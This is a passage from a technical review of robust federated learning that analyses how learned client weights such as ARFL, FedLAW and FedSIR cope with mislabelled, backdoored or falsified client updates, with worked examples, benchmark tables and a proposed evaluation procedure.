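Parsa and colleagues suggest filtering out unusually low losses using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the reported losses from their median. When the corrupted client reports zero, the median is 0.5 and the MAD is 0.1, so the report is five MADs below the median and looks suspicious. But if the client reports 0.4, it matches the lowest clean loss, so no test on the losses alone can distinguish the two clients.

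FedASL, which gives less weight to losses far from the median in either direction, has the same weakness. With the settings used earlier, it gives the corrupted client a weight of 0.06 if the client reports a loss of zero and 0.24 if the client reports 0.5. In the second case, the reported losses are closer together, and the clean client with a loss of 0.7 becomes the outlier.

A cap on each weight limits the damage a single client can do. Adding a cap of 0.25 to ARFL would reduce the bad client's weight at λ = 50 from 0.90 to 0.25. A cap is less effective against a group. If three of ten clients report false losses and the cap is 1/7, they can still hold 43% of the weight together.

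#### Checking losses at the server

The server can't recompute a client's loss without the client's data, but it can sometimes show that a report is impossible. In softmax regression, the gradient on one sample has length at most √2 · R · (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the sample's label and R is the greatest length of an input. Since 1 − p is never more than −ln p, which is the loss, a client's average gradient satisfies

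‖g_i‖ ≤ √2 · R · L_i

If R = 1, a client that sends a gradient of length 0.3 must have a loss of at least 0.21. Reporting a loss of zero would therefore expose the client, but reporting 0.4 would not. The check works only if the gradient is genuine, and the bound doesn't apply directly to deep networks.

With a few trusted samples, the server can test each client's returned model itself and no longer needs the report.

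### Data that several clients corrupt in the same way

Corrupted clients can also keep their weight while reporting everything correctly if they collude, which ARFL assumes they don't. A group that labels its data by a shared rule can have low losses.

The objective shows when such a group could win. Suppose all N clients have M/N samples each, and ARFL puts equal weight on a fraction φ of them, whose average loss is L. Each of these φN clients has a weight of 1/(φN), so the penalty is

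(λ/2) · φN · (1/(φN))² · (N/M) = λ/(2Mφ)

and the objective has the value L + λ/(2Mφ). The penalty therefore favours the larger group, while the loss favours the group that is easier to fit.

Compare a clean group of 70% with a coordinated group of 30% whose labels the model can fit perfectly. At λ = M, the clean solution has the value L + 0.71 and the coordinated one has 0 + 1.67. The clean solution is better as long as the clean clients' loss is below about 0.95. For other shares, the limit at λ = M is:

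| Coordinated share | The clean solution is better if its loss is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.44 |
| 20% | 1.88 |
| 30% | 0.95 |
| 40% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0 |

When the clean and corrupted groups are the same size, their penalties are equal, so the group that is easier to fit gets the weight, whatever the value of λ. The earlier five-against-five example had the same symmetry problem, but here the wrong labels have an advantage if they are simpler, for instance if they are all the same.

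The limits are proportional to λ, so making λ ten times smaller lowers the limit for a 30% group to 0.095. A larger λ raises the limits, but also lets corrupted clients keep some weight when the model fits the clean clients.

#### Where training ends up

This calculation compares two candidate solutions but doesn't prove that training will reach the better one. Extending the earlier idealised training example slightly, under the same assumptions, shows how training can fail to reach it. Suppose 30% of the clients share a wrong rule that a model can fit perfectly. The clean clients' labels are harder to predict, and even the best model for them has a loss of 0.9. Suppose also that no label is plausible under both rules.

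At λ = M, the clean solution has an objective value of 1.61, better than the coordinated solution's 1.67. But training starts from the FedAvg weights, where the model fits a mixture of both rules. Its loss there is 1.26 on clean clients and 1.20 on coordinated ones, so the first update moves weight towards the coordinated clients. Repeating the two steps leads to a stable mixture in which the coordinated clients have about 43% of the weight. The mixture's objective value is 1.74, worse than either solution, but neither step can improve it alone.

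### Backdoors that leave ordinary accuracy intact

A coordinated group may want only to plant a backdoor. A backdoored model gives a chosen answer when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, and answers correctly on other inputs. An attacker can often do this by adding the trigger to some training images and changing their labels.

Losses are a poor way to detect this kind of corruption. A flexible model can learn the trigger without unlearning anything else, so it can fit the attacker's data just as well as the clean data. That would break ARFL's assumption that corrupted clients have higher losses under the best model for the pooled data.

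The client may keep most of its weight even before the model has learned the trigger. Suppose 90% of its samples are ordinary, with a loss of 0.5, and the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 1% on the other 10%, for a loss of 4.6. The client's average loss is then 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 4.6 = 0.91. If this client replaces the bad one in the five-client example, it gets a weight of 0.14 at λ = 500, compared with 0.20 under FedAvg.

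Clean clients also do little to correct a backdoor. Their images don't contain the trigger, so their losses hardly change when the model learns to misclassify images that do. Reducing the attacker's weight may slow this learning without preventing it.

Parsa and colleagues test FedLAW against a backdoor attack, but the attack uses random labels, so the model has no fixed answer to learn. On CIFAR-10, with 40% of clients malicious and moderately heterogeneous data, FedLAW reached 70.1% ordinary test accuracy and undefended FedAvg reached 69.7%, but ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether the attack worked.

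Those numbers show that the two methods had similar ordinary accuracy. To test protection against a targeted backdoor, an experiment must measure how often the model assigns the attacker's chosen label to images with the trigger. It should also include clients with mostly correct data, since clients that give every image a random label are easier to detect from their losses.

### Small shifts within the normal spread

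Clients that can alter their updates can also avoid standing out by using the Little Is Enough (LIE) attack (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), which exploits the assumption that an update close to the centre must be harmless.

Suppose the clean clients' average gradient has length 1, but sampling noise across many parameters puts each clean client's gradient about 10 away from that average. The malicious clients all send a gradient of length 4 that points in the opposite direction to the clean average. This gradient is only 5 away from the average, so it is closer than the clean clients' own gradients.

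| Malicious clients' weight | Average gradient in the honest direction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 4 = 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.8 · 1 − 0.2 · 4 = 0 |
| 40% | 0.6 · 1 − 0.4 · 4 = −1 |

When 40% of clients are malicious, following the average would increase the clean clients' loss. Distance-based weights make this worse. When distances are measured from the honest average, Weiszfeld's formula gives each malicious client twice the weight of a clean one.

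FedLAW's alignment score can also favour the malicious clients in this example. If the gradients stay about the same at the trial model, then with 10% of clients malicious, the average gradient points in the honest direction with length 0.5, and the malicious clients score badly. With 40% malicious, the average is reversed, so the malicious gradients point the same way as it does, while the clean ones, on average, point the opposite way.

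#### Must an aligned attack be weak?

Parsa and colleagues argue that corrupted clients can't do much harm if their gradients follow the same direction as honest clients' gradients, especially since FedLAW caps each client's weight. They cite the LIE results as evidence.

The argument is reasonable if "aligned" means that the malicious gradients point in nearly the same direction as the honest average. But LIE only requires them to stay within the spread of the clean updates, and when that spread is large, a malicious gradient can point in a different direction. The cap also helps less than the argument implies. Parsa and colleagues assume that the number of clients is usually much larger than the number of malicious ones, but if 40% of the clients are malicious, they can hold two-thirds of the weight even under the tightest cap.

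FedLAW's own results on harder image tasks contradict the claim that such attacks are necessarily weak. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table uses the highly heterogeneous split (q = 0.9) for CIFAR-10 and the moderate one (q = 0.6) for CIFAR-100.

| Accuracy (%) under LIE | 10% malicious | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FedLAW | 66.5 | 61.8 | 46.2 | 28.3 |
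| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 66.5 | 64.3 | 51.7 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-100, FedLAW | 40.9 | 36.9 | 20.3 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100, FedAvg | 43.1 | 40.9 | 28.3 | 9.0 |

On CIFAR-10 at q = 0.9, with 40% of clients malicious, FedLAW's accuracy was about 59% to 60% under four of the five attacks and roughly 30 points lower under LIE. Undefended FedAvg was also about eight points less accurate under LIE than under label flipping.

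FedLAW's average accuracy against LIE never exceeded FedAvg's on either dataset, at any share of malicious clients or either level of heterogeneity. With 10% of clients malicious, the difference on CIFAR-10 was negligible. Larger malicious groups did much more damage, as in the example above, but these experiments don't show whether a reversed average was the cause.

### Slightly false losses with harmful gradients

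A client can combine a false loss with a harmful gradient. FedLAW is a natural target because its score adds the two kinds of evidence, so a low reported loss can compensate for poor alignment. Starting from equal weights, corrupted client j scores at least as high as clean client i if

γ (g_j − g_i) · ḡ′ + L_i − L_j ≥ 0

where L_j is the loss that client j reports at the trial model.

The step size γ determines how much the client gains by misreporting its loss. In the earlier four-client example, Client 4 reverses its gradient. At γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, it would score only 0.175 even if it reported a loss of zero, which is lower than any clean client's score. At γ = 0.1, it nearly ties with Client 2 when it reports its true loss of 1.805. If it reported 1.7 instead, it would score clearly higher than Client 2, and the server would exclude Client 2.

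#### Why the argument for recovery is incomplete

Parsa and colleagues acknowledge that a client may temporarily gain weight this way. They argue that the larger weight then makes the client's misalignment more visible, so FedLAW reduces the weight again in later rounds.

That doesn't follow from the score alone. As a client gains weight, its own gradient makes up more of the average the server compares it with, so the client looks better aligned. In the four-client example at γ = 0.1, with three clients sharing the weight equally, Client 4's alignment improves from −0.19 in the first round to −0.11 in the second, which reduces the penalty for its reversed gradient.

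The argument for recovery therefore relies on the resilience theorem's guarantee that the average keeps pointing in the honest direction. But that guarantee can fail on heterogeneous data even with one corrupted client, and it is weaker still when the reported losses may be false.

#### The under-reporting experiment

Parsa and colleagues tested this attack on MNIST with 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, and highly heterogeneous data. Each malicious client reversed its gradient, added a small random vector, and reported a loss equal to the clean clients' mean or up to one standard deviation below it.

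The malicious clients' average weight started at 0.005. It fell below 0.0001 after about 22 rounds when they reported the clean mean as their loss, and after about 28 rounds when they reported one standard deviation below that. Under-reporting delayed their exclusion but did not prevent it. This is good evidence that FedLAW can withstand small false losses from clients whose gradients are clearly reversed.

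The false reports may have given the malicious clients little advantage, though. In a separate MNIST test with the same heterogeneity and share of malicious clients, the clean clients' losses differed from their mean by only about 0.04 on average. If the spread was similar here, one standard deviation was probably around 0.05. The experiment also didn't combine false losses with LIE, whose gradients are harder to distinguish from clean ones.

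Parsa and colleagues limited the test to one standard deviation because they expect a simple filter to catch reports 1.5 or two standard deviations below the mean. This is doubtful when 40% of clients report the same value. If the clean losses follow a normal distribution and all malicious clients report two standard deviations below the clean mean, the median of all reports falls by almost one standard deviation. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is then also about one standard deviation, so the false reports are only one MAD from the median. A filter based on the mean and standard deviation of all reports wouldn't flag them either.

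#### Waiting until the weights stop changing

Corrupted clients can also exploit FedLAW's schedule for saving communication. Parsa and colleagues update the client weights only in the first 20 rounds, because they assume that attacks begin early and find that the weights change little afterwards. A client that behaves honestly for those rounds can keep its weight when it later starts to send harmful gradients.

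Freezing the weights could help even clients that attack early. In the under-reporting experiment, the malicious clients' weights didn't collapse until after round 20, so freezing them at that point could have left these clients with some influence. Parsa and colleagues suggest updating the weights for longer or periodically when attacks may start late, though this requires more communication.

### Whether bad data can do as much as false updates

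Clients that run software they can't alter may be able to corrupt their data but not their updates. How much this restricts them is debated. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) that bad data can reproduce the effect of any gradient attack in certain personalised systems, where each client has its own model. Their result requires a system that learns reliably when clients have enough data.

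A single-parameter example shows how one client can control the final model through its data alone. Suppose three clean clients have losses ½(θ − c_i)², with c = 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8, and a fourth client wants the final model to be θ = 5. Under equal weights, it can do this with data for which c = 14, because (2.0 + 2.2 + 1.8 + 14)/4 = 5. It can then follow the training procedure honestly, without sending false gradients.

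But a Byzantine client can send sequences of updates that no fixed dataset would produce. For example, a client with c = 2 that reverses its gradient sends +2 at θ = 0 and +1 at θ = 1. To send the same values honestly, it would need data with c = −2 at θ = 0 and c = 0 at θ = 1, so its data would have to change between rounds.

If all inputs have length at most 1, a softmax-regression gradient can't be longer than √2, whatever the labels. This bound gives the server less protection if it can't enforce a limit on the inputs.

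Farhadkhani and colleagues showed in 2024 that both threats cause errors of the same order. The errors can still differ by a constant factor, and the result is compatible with the stability gap that Boudou and colleagues found.

With learned weights, bad data also differ from a Byzantine attack because an honestly reported loss can reveal the corruption. In the example with c = 14, the fourth client's true loss is 98 at θ = 0 and still 40.5 at θ = 5, far above the clean clients' losses, so a method that uses honest losses can exclude it. If the client can also report a false loss, the server has to find the corruption in the update itself or test the model on trusted data.

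## Testing whether learned weights help

A method with learned weights can beat federated averaging for reasons unrelated to the weights. For example, the 2023 proxy-data method gained 4.4 points on clean data, where there were no bad clients to exclude. A useful test must separate the effect of the weights from that of the method's other changes, and measure how much a perfect weighting could have gained.

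### A test procedure

1. Choose the method's settings before corrupting any data, and keep them for every run. For ARFL this means one value of λ, and for FedLAW one limit on the number of clients with non-zero weight.
2. Corrupt none of the clients, then 10%, 20% and so on. Repeat each run with several random seeds.
3. At each share, also train FedAvg twice, once on all clients and once on the clean clients only.
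4. Report the accuracy on clean test data, the total weight of the corrupted clients, and the accuracy for clean clients whose data are unusual.
5. Train FedAvg again from the start with the final learned weights held fixed.

The two FedAvg runs are reference points for judging a method's accuracy. If FedAvg reaches 60% when trained on all clients and 72% when trained only on the clean ones, a method that reaches 69% has recovered three quarters of the lost accuracy. The run without corruption shows how much accuracy, if any, the method loses when all the data is clean.

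The total weight a method gives to the corrupted clients shows whether it identified them. If accuracy rises while that weight stays at its FedAvg level, something other than downweighting those clients caused the gain. The fifth step provides a second check by running FedAvg with the learned weights. If the weights caused the method's gain, most of it should remain.

Results for clients with clean but unusual data should be reported separately, because an average over all clients hides them. Testers should choose these clients in advance, for example a hospital that uses a different scanner from the others, since picking the clients with the worst results afterwards would make any method look unfair.

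### ARFL against four other methods

Li and colleagues compared ARFL with FedAvg, the geometric median (RFA), Multi-Krum and clustered federated learning. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over five random seeds on CIFAR-10, with the data split evenly among 100 clients.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Labels shuffled, 30% | Labels shuffled, 50% | Labels all one class, 50% | Noisy inputs, 50% |
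|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 73.6 ± 0.4 | 61.2 ± 1.8 | 47.0 ± 7.5 | 51.8 ± 7.8 | 73.6 ± 0.5 |
| RFA | 71.4 ± 0.5 | 57.9 ± 3.2 | 40.3 ± 9.1 | 40.9 ± 11.1 | 73.7 ± 0.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.0 ± 0.9 | 59.3 ± 9.3 | 52.3 ± 14 | 48.0 ± 10.3 | 73.5 ± 0.5 |
| Clustered | 71.7 ± 0.4 | 52.5 ± 1.7 | 50.3 ± 2.0 | 51.7 ± 0.9 | 55.3 ± 2.0 |
| ARFL | 73.4 ± 0.4 | 71.7 ± 1.0 | 69.7 ± 0.7 | 70.3 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.8 |

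With half the clients' labels shuffled, ARFL leads FedAvg by 22.7 points. The standard error of that difference is about 3.4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With noisy inputs, ARFL is 0.3 points behind FedAvg, with a standard error of 0.4, so there is no detectable difference. RFA trails FedAvg by 6.7 points at 50% shuffling, but the standard error is 5.3, so five seeds are too few to establish that RFA is worse.

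ARFL's results also vary much less between seeds than FedAvg's. On the FEMNIST handwriting data with half the clients shuffled, ARFL reached 81.4 ± 0.4%, while FedAvg reached 39.7 ± 20.8%. On Shakespeare the gain was smaller, 51.6 ± 0.7% against 47.7 ± 5.0%. This stability matters in practice because an operator trains the final model once and can't average over five seeds.

RFA does poorly at 50% because corrupted clients are often in the majority. The server picks 20 of the 100 clients in each round, and in about 40% of rounds more than half of those 20 are corrupted. At 30%, fewer than one round in 100 has a corrupted majority, yet RFA still does no better than FedAvg, so that result must have another cause. Shuffled labels probably produce updates that are too close to the rest to be identified by distance.

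#### What is missing from the comparison

The comparison does not include FedAvg trained on only the clean clients. The closest substitute is FedAvg with all 100 clients clean, which reaches 73.6% accuracy. Measured against that, ARFL recovers 85% of the accuracy lost at both 30% and 50% shuffling. The true figure is probably higher, because training on only the clean clients would use less data (half as much at 50% shuffling) and so would probably score below 73.6%.

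Li and colleagues don't test the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, although these are among the simplest robust rules. They also don't test FLTrust, which they discuss, or training with a loss function that tolerates wrong labels. The CIFAR-10 data is split evenly between clients, and the differences between clients in FEMNIST and Shakespeare are fairly mild.

ARFL also fails the first step of the procedure, because λ was 10,000M on clean data and M on corrupted data. At 10,000M, a client whose loss is 1 above average has its weight reduced by only 0.01%, so the clean column effectively measures FedAvg. The runs with noisy inputs partly fill this gap, because they used λ = M and the noise does almost no harm on CIFAR-10, which makes them close to a clean run at that setting. ARFL's 73.3% on CIFAR-10 with noisy inputs suggests that λ = M reduces accuracy only slightly when clients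 hold similar data.

In the table, RFA and Multi-Krum both do better with noisy inputs than with clean ones, Multi-Krum by more than six points, and it is unclear why. The noise may have acted as regularisation, or the runs may have differed in some other way. Either way, Multi-Krum's 67.0% on clean data is weak evidence that robust rules hurt performance when the data is clean.

### When the plain average is hard to beat

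In the even split, ARFL beats plain averaging by a wide margin. However, Peng and colleagues prove that when clients' clean data differ strongly, the plain average is order-optimal under wrong labels. This means that no method in a very broad class can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

The reason is that wrong labels can move a gradient only a limited distance, as mentioned earlier. In softmax regression, the part of the gradient for class k is the input multiplied by p_k − y_k, where p_k is the model's probability for class k, and y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Changing a label from 3 to 6 changes only y_3 and y_6, so the gradient moves by exactly √2 times the length of the input, whatever the model's parameters are. If one client in ten has only wrong labels, the average over the ten clients moves by at most a tenth of that.

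A robust rule may discard unusual clean clients, so its error grows as the clean clients differ more from each other, even if the corrupted client does hardly any harm.

#### The condition and the bound

Let δ be the share of corrupted clients. When labels are wrong, the plain average has an error (a squared gradient) of order δ²A², where A bounds the distance between a corrupted client's gradient and the clean average. A robust rule has an error of order ρ²ξ², with the same constants, where ξ is the largest distance between a clean client's gradient and the clean average. The coefficient ρ depends on the rule, but it is at least δ/(1 − 2δ) for δ up to one third.

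The plain average therefore has the smaller bound whenever A < ξ/(1 − 2δ). With 20% of clients corrupted, this means A must be less than about 1.67ξ. If each class belongs to a single client, A is at most of the same order as ξ. If all clients hold similar data, ξ is close to zero and the robust rules have the advantage.

The lower bound comes from two cases that no algorithm can tell apart. Suppose that in both, eight hospitals send one kind of data and two send another. In the first case, the two hospitals with the rarer data are corrupted. In the second, those two are clean but unusual, and two of the other eight are corrupted. A correct model would give the rarer data no weight in the first case and 25% in the second, because two of the eight clean hospitals hold it.

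| Weight on the rarer kind of data | Case 1, should be 0% | Case 2, should be 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, 20% | 20 points too high | 5 points too low |
| Excluding the two hospitals, 0% | Correct | 25 points too low |

Excluding the two gives zero error in one case, but in the other it gives a larger error than the plain average's worst. In general, the error is at least δ² min(A², ξ²)/8 in at least one of the two cases.

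#### Whether this reaches learned weights

The lower bound applies to any algorithm whose output doesn't depend on being told which clients are clean, including ARFL and FedLAW. So in the worst case on very heterogeneous data, learned weights can improve on the plain average only by a constant factor. This argument doesn't cover a server that has trusted samples.

However, a method that does badly in the second case may still be the better choice if the first is far more common. Peng and colleagues don't test ARFL or FedLAW, so their experiments don't show how learned weights compare with the average. Their analysis also assumes that every client sends its momentum (a running average of its gradients) after each step. FedAvg clients take many steps before they send anything, and a difference that is bounded at each step can add up over several passes through the data.

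An order-optimal average can still be inaccurate. ARFL's experiments corrupted up to half the clients, which made δ large, and split the data evenly, which made ξ small. According to the theory, the average should do badly under these conditions.

#### How the average fared in tests

Peng and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST, split among ten clients at several Dirichlet concentrations (lower values make the split more uneven). One client changed a chosen fraction of its labels from b to 9 − b. They compared averaging with the trimmed mean, FABA and LFighter. LFighter defends against flipped labels by grouping the clients' gradients and discarding the smaller, denser groups.

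| Concentration | Labels flipped at one client | Plain average (%) | Trimmed mean (%) | FABA (%) | LFighter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 94.2 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 80.5 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.03 | All | 83.1 | 75.1 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | 40% | 94.2 | 78.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

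When 40% of the labels were flipped, the average was best at every concentration of 0.1 or less. When all of them were flipped, it fell eleven points behind LFighter at concentrations of 0.1 and 0.03, and led only at 0.01. The claim in the paper's title that the average is more robust than robust rules therefore holds for mild errors or extreme heterogeneity. Otherwise, finding the bad client can still help a great deal.

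The row with no flipped labels may be the most useful for an operator. At a concentration of 0.01, the trimmed mean lost more than 14 points even though every label was correct. A comparison that starts at 10% or 30% corruption would not show this loss.

In the most extreme split, where each class belonged to one client, the average won on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and generally still won with two or three of the ten clients corrupted. But with ten classes and ten clients, each corrupted client held all the training images of its class. FedAvg on only the clean clients couldn't have learned that class either, so with one corrupted client even a perfect weighting could reach at most 90% accuracy. This split shows that robust rules can do harm, but it leaves little room for any weighting to improve accuracy.

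### Clients with some wrong labels

As the flipping runs at 40% suggest, a low client weight discards a client's correct labels along with its wrong ones, and a client with 40% wrong labels still has 60% correct ones. *FedSIR* (Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this loss by running FedAvg with and without the noisy clients.

Ten clients each held part of CIFAR-10, split with a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5. Three had correct labels, and the other seven had symmetric label noise. All runs used a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

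| Accuracy (%), by share of wrong labels at the seven noisy clients | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg on all ten clients | 83.1 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 71.6 | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| FedAvg without the noisy clients | 78.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| FedSIR | 84.1 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 83.6 | 83.2 |

When seven of ten clients had half their labels wrong, FedAvg with no defence was still more accurate than FedAvg on the clean clients alone. Excluding the mislabelled clients became better somewhere between 50% and 60% wrong labels. The clean-only run is therefore not an upper limit on what a method can achieve when clients are partly mislabelled. A better upper limit is FedAvg on the same ten clients with every label correct, which reached 86.8% accuracy.

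The crossover depends on the concentration. At a concentration of 2, it was at a noise level of about 50%. At 0.1, excluding the noisy clients was better at every noise level, scoring 76.9%, compared with at most 73.7% when they were included.

#### How much graded weights could gain

A rough model explains the crossover and shows what a better weighting might achieve. Treat each sample as a vote for a label. Among K classes, if a client has a share r of symmetric noise, the true label leads each other label by

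s = 1 − rK/(K − 1)

For ten classes, s is 1 with clean labels, 0.56 at 40% noise and 0 at 90%. Assume also that chance scatters every client's votes equally. With clients of equal size and weights α_i, the evidence is then worth as much as that of

(Σ_i α_i s_i)² / Σ_i α_i²

clean clients. If all s_i are 1, this is the effective number of clients, the same idea as the effective number of samples in ARFL's bound. The expression is largest when each weight is proportional to s_i.

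| Wrong labels at seven of ten clients | Equal weights | Noisy clients excluded | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 40% | 4.7 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

In the model, exclusion overtakes equal weights at 58% noise, which agrees with the experiment at a concentration of 0.5, though this may be partly luck because the model ignores differences between the clients' data. The model suggests that graded weights are most valuable near this crossover, where they improve on the better of exclusion and equal weights by as much as having about a quarter more clean clients would. They add almost nothing to FedAvg at 30% noise or to exclusion at 80%.

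Even with the best weights, much of the damage from label noise remains. At 40% noise, the ten clients are as useful as about five clean ones, but correcting their labels would make them as useful as ten.

### FedSIR: correcting labels with the help of clean clients

FedSIR looks for noisy clients in the features that a neural network computes, the list of numbers by which it represents each image. It works in three stages:

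1. Each client trains briefly on its own data. For every label, it then finds the main direction along which the features of its images lie. With correct labels, the directions for cats and lorries differ. With many wrong labels, both sets are mixtures, so their directions become similar. The client reports the average overlap between the directions and the average squared overlap, and the server uses these two numbers to sort the clients into a clean and a noisy group.
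2. The clean clients' directions become references for each class. A noisy client compares its images with them every 20 rounds. It changes a label only if two tests choose the same class, one based on the main direction and one on the remaining directions.
3. All clients go on training. The noisy ones also learn to imitate the shared model's predictions, and the server gives them less weight if their parameters are far from those of every clean client.

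The weights in the third stage are

α_i = m_i e^(−d_i) / Σ_j m_j e^(−d_j)

where d_i is zero for a clean client. For a noisy one it is the distance between its parameters and those of the nearest clean client. Using the nearest client instead of the clean average protects a noisy client whose data resemble only some of the clean clients' data.

The formula has no adjustable scale, so its effect depends on the size of the model. A distance of 0.6 reduces a client's weight relative to a clean client to 55% of its usual value. In a network with 11 million parameters, about the size of the one used here, a difference of 0.001 in each parameter gives a distance of 3.3, which reduces the relative weight to 4%. Anyone applying the rule to another network should check the resulting weights and rescale the distances if necessary.

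#### What the weights contribute

Gholami and colleagues removed one component at a time, which is close to the fifth step of the test procedure. They again used three clean clients, but with a concentration of 1.

| Accuracy (%), by share of wrong labels | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FedSIR | 85.2 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Without distance-aware weights | 85.7 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
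| Without relabelling | 85.1 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 80.0 |

The weights lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points at 30% and 50% noise and raised it by 0.6 to 0.8 points at 70% and 90%. Relabelling made almost no difference at 30% noise but raised accuracy by 4.5 points at 90%. Gholami and colleagues describe the weights as a safeguard against badly corrupted updates rather than a way to raise accuracy under moderate noise.

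These differences are hard to distinguish from chance. The paper reports error margins of roughly 0.7 points for them, which is about the sampling error expected from a test set of 10,000 images at this accuracy. Variation between training runs would add to that. The weights also act on clients whose labels FedSIR has already corrected, so the ablation doesn't show how the weights would affect plain FedAvg.

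FedSIR needs enough clean clients to cover every class. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Gholami and colleagues used five to seven clean clients out of ten. Excluding the noisy clients gave 56.6% accuracy at a concentration of 0.5, compared with 59.7% for FedSIR at 30% noise and 61.9% for FedAvg with all labels correct. The possible gain over excluding noisy clients was therefore smaller than on CIFAR-10.

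They tested only symmetric noise and left less regular errors to future work. The eye-disease study *OCT-FedSIR* also uses symmetric noise. Real diagnostic errors are unlikely to be symmetric, since doctors confuse similar conditions more often than dissimilar ones. Because each client computes its own two numbers in the first stage, a dishonest client could also report values that make its data look clean.

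### FedRG: when every client is equally noisy

In the FedRG experiments described earlier, every client had the same share of wrong labels, so any gain had to come from treating some of a client's samples differently from others.

FedRG first trains the network without labels. It shows the network two altered versions of the same photograph and teaches it to represent them alike and other photographs differently. Each client then sorts its images into groups by their features, with an extra background category for images that fit nowhere. Let γ_g be the degree to which an image belongs to group g, and β_{y,g} the share of group g among the client's images labelled y. The image's label gets the score

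Σ_g β_{y,g} γ_g

Suppose an image belongs 90% to group 1 and 10% to group 2. Of the client's cat images, 80% fall in group 1 and 20% in group 2. For its dog images, the shares are 30% and 70%. The label "cat" then scores 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74, and "dog" scores 0.9 · 0.3 + 0.1 · 0.7 = 0.34. If the image is labelled "dog", FedRG is likely to treat it as mislabelled.

The client keeps training on suspicious samples, but through an additional layer that learns which labelling errors the client tends to make. If the client often labels cats as dogs, the layer turns a prediction of "cat" into a mixture of "cat" and "dog" before comparing it with the label, so the main network can keep predicting "cat". Each client keeps its own layer, and accuracy fell when Wen and colleagues averaged the layers across clients.

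FedRG's other ablations removed the layer, the training without labels, or the loss function that tolerates wrong labels, and each removal reduced accuracy. None of these ablations changed the client weights, so FedRG is evidence for handling errors within each client but doesn't test whether learned weights help.

### MaskedOptim: noise that rises from client to client

Real clients probably vary in how noisy their data is, rather than splitting into a clean and a noisy group. In *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization*, Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025) increase the share of wrong labels evenly from the first client to the last. With ten clients and a maximum of 45%, the shares would be 0%, 5%, 10% and so on.

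The MaskedOptim method still first splits the clients into two groups. Clients in the cleaner group train as usual. In the noisier group, each sample gets an adjustable estimate of its true label, which the client updates by gradient descent together with the network. Samples with high losses are probably mislabelled, so a mask stops their original labels from influencing the estimates. The server combines all the models with a geometric median instead of an average.

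When noise rises evenly across clients, any boundary between the two groups is partly arbitrary. A client just above it gets the full treatment, while one just below it trains on its errors unchanged. Putting a client in the wrong group is still a milder mistake than excluding the wrong client, because every client contributes.

Jiang and colleagues compared MaskedOptim with sixteen other methods on three image datasets and one text dataset, and report that it was robust. Since MaskedOptim changes both the local training and the way the server combines models, its overall accuracy doesn't show how much the median contributes. Running the same local training with FedAvg weights would isolate the median's effect.

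### Why results from different papers don't line up

FedRG and FedSIR have both been tested on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, a ResNet-18 network and 40% symmetric noise. Their papers nevertheless report very different results for the same methods:

| Accuracy (%) at 40% symmetric noise | In the FedRG paper, global noise | In the FedSIR paper |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 42.6 | 73.6 |
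| FedCorr | 35.8 | 60.6 |
| FedNoRo | 40.1 | 76.6 |
| FedELC | 47.6 | 78.2 |

All ten clients were noisy in the FedRG experiment, while the FedSIR results table lists five clean ones (the paper's text gives three). FedSIR's network was also pretrained on ImageNet. These differences change FedAvg's score by 31 points, far more than any method's lead over its rivals. They also change the ranking, since FedNoRo is worse than FedAvg in one paper and better in the other. FedNoRo looks for noisy clients and reduces their weight using a distance rule like FedSIR's. This can't help much if every client is equally noisy.

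Shared benchmarks for federated learning with noisy labels, such as FedNoisy and FNBench, can remove some of this confusion. Wen and colleagues take their two kinds of label changes from FedNoisy, and Jiang and colleagues follow FNBench, among others, to define their noise. A benchmark for client weights would also need to vary how unevenly errors are spread over clients.

A test should include human labelling errors too. Jiang and colleagues use the CIFAR-N datasets, in which paid annotators relabelled the CIFAR photographs. Annotators tend to mislabel images that are hard to recognise, which makes their errors harder to detect than randomly changed labels.

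### Choosing a method

Each row of the table gives a method to try first, with plain FedAvg as a comparison. "Similar" and "different" refer to the data of the clean clients. The recommendations for clients with very different data are the least certain, because no experiment described here compares ARFL, FedLAW, label correction and the plain average on the same split.

| Corruption | Share of clients | Clean clients' data | Trusted data | Try first |
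|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise in the inputs | Up to half | Similar | None | FedAvg |
| Mostly wrong labels, independent errors | Up to half, possibly more | Similar | None | ARFL, with λ = M fixed in advance |
| Mostly wrong labels, independent errors | A small minority | Very different | None | FedAvg, with LFighter as a second candidate |
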